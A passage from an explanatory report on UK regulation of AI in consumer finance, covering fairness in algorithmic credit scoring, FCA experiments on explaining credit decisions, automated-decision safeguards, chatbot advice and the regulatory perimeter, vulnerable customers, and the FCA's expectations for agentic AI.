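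A more basic obstacle is that a lender needs to know, or be able to estimate, which group people belong to, at least in its training data. For lenders that cannot, the review suggests only two options, sharing knowledge across the industry and using judgement to look for suspicious rules. It describes these as imperfect substitutes, and nobody has established how well they work.

### What tests on borrowers' data found

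The main British test of whether machine learning makes credit scoring less fair predates the Duty. Bono, Croxson and Giles (2021), in *Algorithmic fairness in credit scoring*, used the credit files of 800,000 UK borrowers to simulate a switch from logistic regression to machine learning, and compared accuracy and error rates by gender, race, health and deprivation. The new models were more accurate overall. Accuracy and error rates differed between some groups under logistic regression, and the switch neither worsened nor removed those differences.

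American evidence is less reassuring. Fuster and colleagues (2022) put machine learning into a model of the US mortgage market. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* summarises their results as showing that credit expanded overall, but that the gap in interest rates between racial groups could widen. According to the FCA's review, minority borrowers are disadvantaged partly because models infer race and partly because they target individual risk more accurately.

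These findings are compatible because Bono and colleagues measured accuracy and errors, while Fuster and colleagues studied who gets credit and at what price. Two groups can have equal error rates but different approval rates and prices, as Groups 1 and 2 did. The British result is good evidence that machine learning need not make errors less equal, but weaker evidence about access to credit.

In the FCA research paper *An empirical analysis of pricing differences by demographic characteristics*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues (2025) studied the prices borrowers pay for UK mortgages, using a machine learning model to predict each mortgage's initial interest rate. After adjusting for risk and type of mortgage, they found no apparent difference by ethnicity, sex, sexual orientation or health. Borrowers with a health condition did have higher initial rates and lower upfront fees on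 average, because they held different types of mortgage.

The FCA says it is unclear whether those borrowers chose such mortgages or could not get others, and it does not rule out unequal access. Adjusting for mortgage type would hide any unfairness in who is offered which type. Financial Institutions News noted that the data also contained too few people from individual minority ethnic groups to compare them.

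### Can borrowers spot a wrong decision?

When a model makes a mistake about one person, that person may be best placed to notice. The FCA tested which kind of explanation helps. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 UK adults from an online panel and randomly assigned each to one of four explanations:

- **Data**: all the information available to the algorithm, including items it did not use, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants.
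- **Factors**: only the details the algorithm used, how important each one was, and whether it made approval more or less likely.
- **Combination**: the factors, plus their sources and averages.
- **Combination with rule**: the same, plus the exact rule, in a form such as "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

Participants saw the profiles of five imaginary applicants and the decision on each. They had to accept or challenge each decision as if they were the applicant. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers. One approval and one refusal were correct, and the other three decisions were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm used a record of a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it relied entirely on past debt collection and did not use an income of £180,000. In the last, it did not use relevant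 details, including an income of £280,000.

The table shows results for the data group and, for the others, the difference from that group in percentage points.

| | Data | Factors | Combination | With rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly, on average | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted the false record | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
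| Spotted the ignored details | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt the information was sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's workings felt better informed and more confident, but did worse overall. Over 90% of every group accepted the correct refusal, so a general drop in suspicion does not explain the result. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see the logic check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. Adding the rule to the combination cut detection of the reliance on one factor from 71% to 59%, which supports this idea. The factors and combination groups did slightly better at spotting the false record, which may be because it is easier to see in a shorter list. The experiment was not designed to test either explanation.

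Participants' understanding also depended on the question. The three groups that saw the factors were 16 to 18 points better at naming the most important one. But only 46% of the data group could correctly describe the algorithm's role, which was to flag risky applications for manual review, and the rule lowered that share by 12 points.

Participants were assigned to the explanations at random, so the explanations caused these differences. It is less certain that real borrowers would show the same differences. Real applicants know their own history, which should help them notice a false record, but they may be upset, short of time or afraid that a challenge will hurt their chances. The researchers also used a simplified model of missed payments to decide which refusals were wrong, and a real lender might have had other reasons to refuse. Three of the five decisions were errors, probably a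 far higher share than a borrower would meet in practice. If false records are the most common mistake in real lending, the data explanation would no longer perform best. Because every participant received some explanation, the experiment cannot show whether any of them is better than none.

The experiment is still useful to firms testing their communications, which the Duty's consumer understanding outcome requires where appropriate. A lender that asked customers only whether they had enough information would have chosen the version with the rule, which produced the worst judgements. A better test would give customers a decision containing a known mistake and see whether they challenge it.

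### What a refused applicant can demand

Belton and colleagues noted that FCA rules do not specifically require lenders to explain how AI assesses creditworthiness. Data protection law does require an explanation when a lender refuses someone automatically. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the relevant part of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The law previously prohibited significant decisions made entirely by machine, with narrow exceptions, but now generally allows them if the firm provides safeguards. The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

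The safeguards apply to decisions that are made without meaningful human involvement and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, gave the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under that draft, a lender can avoid the safeguards only if someone with the authority and training to change the outcome considers each case before the decision takes effect. Having staff spot-check decisions is not enough, and neither is the fact that people designed the system.

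A person refused credit without meaningful human involvement has the right to information about the decision, to put their side, to have a human review it and to contest it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says a loan applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified, and that a general privacy notice is not enough. It also says the reviewer must be able to change the decision and should consider any new evidence from the applicant. The lender has one month to act on a request, with up to two more if the case is complex.

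The information in the ICO's loan example resembles the combination explanation in the FCA's experiment, which made people slightly better at spotting false data but worse at spotting faulty logic. The human reviewer therefore matters more, because the applicant may not raise the real problem. The ICO also suggests that if reviewers often reverse decisions, the system may be faulty. But a lender that receives few challenges cannot assume its model is sound, because its customers may be unable to see what is wrong with it.

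A lender that uses sensitive data such as ethnicity or health in an automated decision generally needs the applicant's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contractual or legal basis. These stricter rules make it harder to correct bias by adjusting each new applicant's data by ethnicity. Treating applicants differently by race could also be direct discrimination under the Equality Act.

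If a member of staff genuinely makes the decision, the new safeguards do not apply, although the applicant can still ask for a copy of their personal data. The safeguards also do not give anyone a right to see the lender's approval rates by group, so a person in Group 2 could win a review of their refusal without learning about the gap between 83% and 76%.

The Information Commission's guidance on AI and automated decisions is not yet final. The Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, the Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

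## Chatbots, advice and vulnerable customers: what surveys and supervision show

A lender that uses an algorithm to refuse someone credit is an authorised firm with duties towards the applicant. But a person who asks a chatbot how to invest £20,000 may be using a bank's software, a specialist advice tool or a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT. All three could give the same wrong answer, but the person's rights would differ. The evidence on chatbots is also weaker than for insurance prices or credit, because it comes mostly from surveys and from supervisors' descriptions of firms. Very little of it records what customers gained or lost.

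### Which chatbots the Duty covers

An authorised firm's own chatbot is part of its service, so the Duty covers it. If a bank's chatbot misstated an overdraft charge, the customer could complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

In *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, the FCA considers other tools according to their purpose. A tool that a company deploys specifically to provide financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit. A general-purpose chatbot does not, because its maker has not set it up to help people with financial advice, research or decisions.

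| Tool | Inside the regulatory perimeter? | Where a user can turn after a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised firm's own chatbot | Yes | The firm, then the Ombudsman |
| Tool built to give financial advice | Probably, so its provider needs authorisation | The same, if the provider is authorised |
| General-purpose chatbot | No | The provider or the courts, with no Ombudsman |

Users of services outside the perimeter also lack the protection of the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which can pay customers when an authorised firm has failed and cannot meet their claims. A company that gives regulated advice without authorisation breaks the law, but its users generally cannot go to the Ombudsman or the Scheme either.

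What an authorised firm's chatbot may tell a customer depends on the firm's permissions. Guidance is general information, such as how an investment fund differs from a savings account, and does not include a recommendation. Personal advice is a recommendation based on the customer's circumstances, which the adviser must investigate first.

Targeted support, which began in April 2026, falls between guidance and full financial advice and covers pensions and investments. A firm with the right permission can make suggestions designed for a group of customers with similar characteristics. It might tell people who have secure incomes, no expensive debts and large cash balances that a certain range of funds could suit people in their position. The firm does not have to examine each person's finances as an adviser would.

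Only 9% of UK consumers took regulated advice in the 12 months to May 2024, according to FCA research on retail investments. Mills listed the £300 billion held in low-interest accounts among the problems AI could help with. A cheap tool that gave sound suggestions could therefore do a lot of good. But a general-purpose chatbot can move from general facts to a personal recommendation within one conversation, and under the FCA's current approach its maker needs no permission to provide either.

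The FCA cannot change the perimeter by itself, because Parliament sets it. In October its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not advocate a change in the law on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

### What users believe about their protection

For the Mills Review, the consultancy Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts in April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports that 16% of them used AI for at least one personal finance task. About a third of those who had shopped for pensions or investments in the past year had used AI to help, as had nearly half of the small group who had sought debt advice.

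The survey asked what people could do if they took investment advice from a general-purpose tool and something went wrong. The correct answer was that they had no formal route to redress.

| | All | Use AI for anything | Use AI for personal finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew there was no formal route | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| Chose at least one route that does not exist | 21% | 24% | 41% |
| Did not know | 39% | 33% | 20% |

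People who used AI for their finances were no more likely than others to know the right answer, but twice as likely to give a wrong one. The survey cannot show whether using AI makes people overconfident or whether overconfident people are quicker to use it. Misplaced confidence seems to go with trust in AI. Among regular users who trusted AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them, 39% thought they could complain, compared with 18% of more sceptical users.

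Yonder also asked people whether they would use hypothetical AI services. Each person saw one of five services, such as managing insurance or moving money between accounts, in three versions. When the AI only made recommendations, 36% said they would definitely or probably use it. This fell to 30% if the AI could act with permission each time, and to 20% if it could act alone within instructions set in advance. The FCA equates that 20% to 11 million adults. Financially vulnerable people, who are among the least able to absorb a mistake, were more willing than average to use this last version, at 28%.

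These answers are a poor predictor of behaviour. In the same survey, only 13% would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, which many autonomous services would need, so some of the 20% probably agreed to the convenience without considering the data access involved. Everyone also saw the versions in order of increasing autonomy, which may have encouraged them to see the last as too autonomous.

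On 24 July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. It found that 44% believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, 32% wrongly expected compensation from the Scheme or the Ombudsman if AI advice went wrong, and 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based only on AI output. Grice (2026), in City AM's *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, put the share of young investors who wrongly thought chatbots were regulated at 40%.

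The 32% and the 21% in Yonder's survey do not show that misunderstanding grew between April and July, because the FCA asked a different question of a younger group with an interest in investing. Even a random sample of 666 people would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Neither survey checked whether the AI's answers were right or whether anyone lost money by following them. Yonder asked people what they had done after using AI to shop for a product. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% said they had compared the AI's advice with other sources, and 14% to 25% said they had followed it. People may exaggerate how carefully they checked, and someone who compares a chatbot's answer with a bad website is no safer. A bank's records of which products customers bought after consulting AI, and how those products turned out, would be much better evidence.

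### Would disclaimers help?

In her October speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial information through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". In November the FCA added that providers should back up the disclaimers with operational safeguards. Makers of general-purpose chatbots are outside the FCA's rules, so they are not obliged to do either.

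Nobody appears to have published a test of whether such disclaimers change what British consumers do. In the July survey, 73% of the young investors already knew that AI can be inaccurate, and 86% understood that they should check its sources, so most would learn nothing new from the familiar warning that a chatbot can make mistakes. More of them were wrong about regulation, which suggests that a line such as "You cannot take a complaint about this answer to the Financial Ombudsman Service" would address a real misunderstanding.

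A disclaimer might still not change users' decisions. In the FCA's experiment on credit explanations, the people who felt best informed made the worst judgements, so a trial of disclaimers should measure more than whether users remember the warning. Researchers could show the disclaimer to a random half of users, give everyone a recommendation with a serious flaw, and compare how many in each group act on it.

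### Customers who do not ask for help

For authorised firms, the harder problem is often knowing who needs help. The FCA's review of the treatment of vulnerable customers, published in March 2025, drew on more than 700 organisations and 1,500 retail customers. *Vulnerable customers*, an article by Asthana and Lovegrove for the accountants Grant Thornton, reports that the review found 58% of vulnerable customers did not tell financial firms about their circumstances.

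MoneyAge's *FCA encourages vulnerable customers to ‘open up’ to firms* reports that, among vulnerable customers who told a firm about their circumstances, 74% said staff asked the right questions, but only 58% said the firm took action to provide the support they needed.

Two articles about the review disagree on how much worse vulnerable customers fare. Both say that 44% of vulnerable customers had a negative experience with a financial firm. Asthana and Lovegrove compare this with 33% of customers generally, and MoneyAge compares it with 42% of customers who were not vulnerable. If all three figures measured the same thing, the figure for customers generally would have to be between 42% and 44%, so at least one comparison is wrong or uses different data. An 11-point gap would be a serious problem, but a two-point gap could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

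AI could help firms identify some vulnerable customers who do not disclose their vulnerability. The FCA's feedback to firms cited as good practice a tool that checks call recordings for mentions of a possible vulnerability, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*. For example, an employee answering a question about a direct debit could miss a caller's mention of a funeral, but software can check every call and alert a specialist team.

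Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 10,000 callers are vulnerable, and 580 of those have not told the bank. A tool that identifies 70% of this silent group would find 406 people. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,000 callers who are not vulnerable, it adds 450 names, so more than half of the new flags are mistakes. These mistakes hardly matter if a flag leads to a friendly call offering help, but they matter a great deal if the bank uses it to cut someone's credit limit. The tool would also miss anyone who never phones, and customers may object to a bank inferring an illness they chose not to mention.

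Identifying vulnerable customers is useful only if the bank then helps them. The charity Money and Mental Health used mystery shoppers to test banks' services. *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?* (Stevens, 2026) reports that some banks identified signs of vulnerability and got customers to the right team faster. Stevens does not credit AI with this, and warns that firms must check whether their improvements work. Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers* reports that most firms in the FCA's work on monitoring could not show how they effectively tracked vulnerable customers' outcomes and acted on them.

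The same technology can also keep customers away from staff. A bank might put a chatbot in front of its phone line and count every conversation that ends without a transfer as a success, whether the customer solved the problem in two minutes or gave up after twenty. Customers who are confused, distressed or unable to type easily are more likely to give up, so the bank could record lower costs and fewer calls while its service for them got worse. The Duty's consumer support outcome requires the bank to look for such obstacles. It could start by phoning a sample of customers who abandoned the chat.

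In Yonder's survey for the FCA, 31% of AI users saw an advantage in not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person. But 59% of all consumers were highly concerned that AI could leave them unable to discuss their needs with a real person. A chatbot that lets customers switch easily to a member of staff would suit both groups.

### The October examples of good and poor practice

The examples that the FCA published on 19 October 2026 include giving customers an easy way to get from a chatbot to a person. Grice reports that some firms had used AI to route customers to a person according to how severe their complaint was, and that others had used it to improve product design. Rusu described poor practice that included tools with no defined need, tools that excluded vulnerable consumers and tools whose capabilities firms had overstated. If a bank promoted a chatbot as able to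 handle any query but it could not recognise a bereavement, the chatbot could fail in all three ways.

The FCA collected the examples from its contact with industry, its supervision and its AI Lab. The trade publication FOW (2026) reported that Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, had written in June that staff were talking to firms about governance, model testing, customer outcomes and explainability. The Lab's contribution includes AI Live Testing, in which firms work with the FCA as they check tools that are ready for use. PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* lists tools that firms were testing in December 2025 to handle complaints, guide spending and saving, support financial advice and resolve debts.

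Some tools excluded vulnerable customers, but examples gathered this way cannot show how common that or any other failing is. Firms that volunteer for the Lab are likely to be more careful than average, or at least more confident, while supervisors spend more time where they suspect problems. Law360's reported figure of more than 200 companies does not settle the question, because it gives neither the number of firms the FCA examined nor the number with each failing.

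The examples also do not add to the law. In a similar publication, *Consumer understanding*, the FCA says its full requirements are in its rules and finalised guidance, and offers examples to help firms learn from each other. On that basis, a bank could lawfully achieve good outcomes in a different way from the one shown in an AI example. Ignoring the examples would be unwise, though. In LawFuel, Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples. The FCA also plans to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

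### When the chatbot can act

On 24 November the FCA published its expectations for agentic AI. It is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

Authorised firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether they build an AI agent or buy it. They must show that they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates and how they would control those risks as they arise and under stress. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that firms must also communicate transparently with customers. The Duty already requires firms to give people the information they need. For an agent that moves savings overnight, this would presumably include what it may do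 without asking, how to stop it and whom to contact if it makes a mistake. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that on 30 November the FCA published further examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits.

The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers' own AI agents. Suppose an agent instructs a bank to move £5,000 to a savings account elsewhere that pays more interest. The bank needs to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, whether the agent may make this transfer and how the customer can get support if it goes wrong. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept such payments and what liabilities they would take on. Refusing every agent would block customers from better rates and protect the bank's own deposits, but accepting them too readily could let a fraudster who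 gains control of an agent empty an account.

Technology companies and social media platforms have to work out which of their products' activities need authorisation. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it. Albu lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation. The FCA accepts that this can be complex, particularly where a language model draws on personal context, and says it will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation.

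A product can come within the FCA's regulatory perimeter after launch. A general-purpose chatbot that explains savings accounts is outside the perimeter today, but if its maker lets it make payments from the user's bank account, the maker may need authorisation for that service, even though the user might notice only a small improvement in convenience. The FCA says it will keep assessing agentic products as they change. It also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, policymakers and technology providers, but has not set a date.
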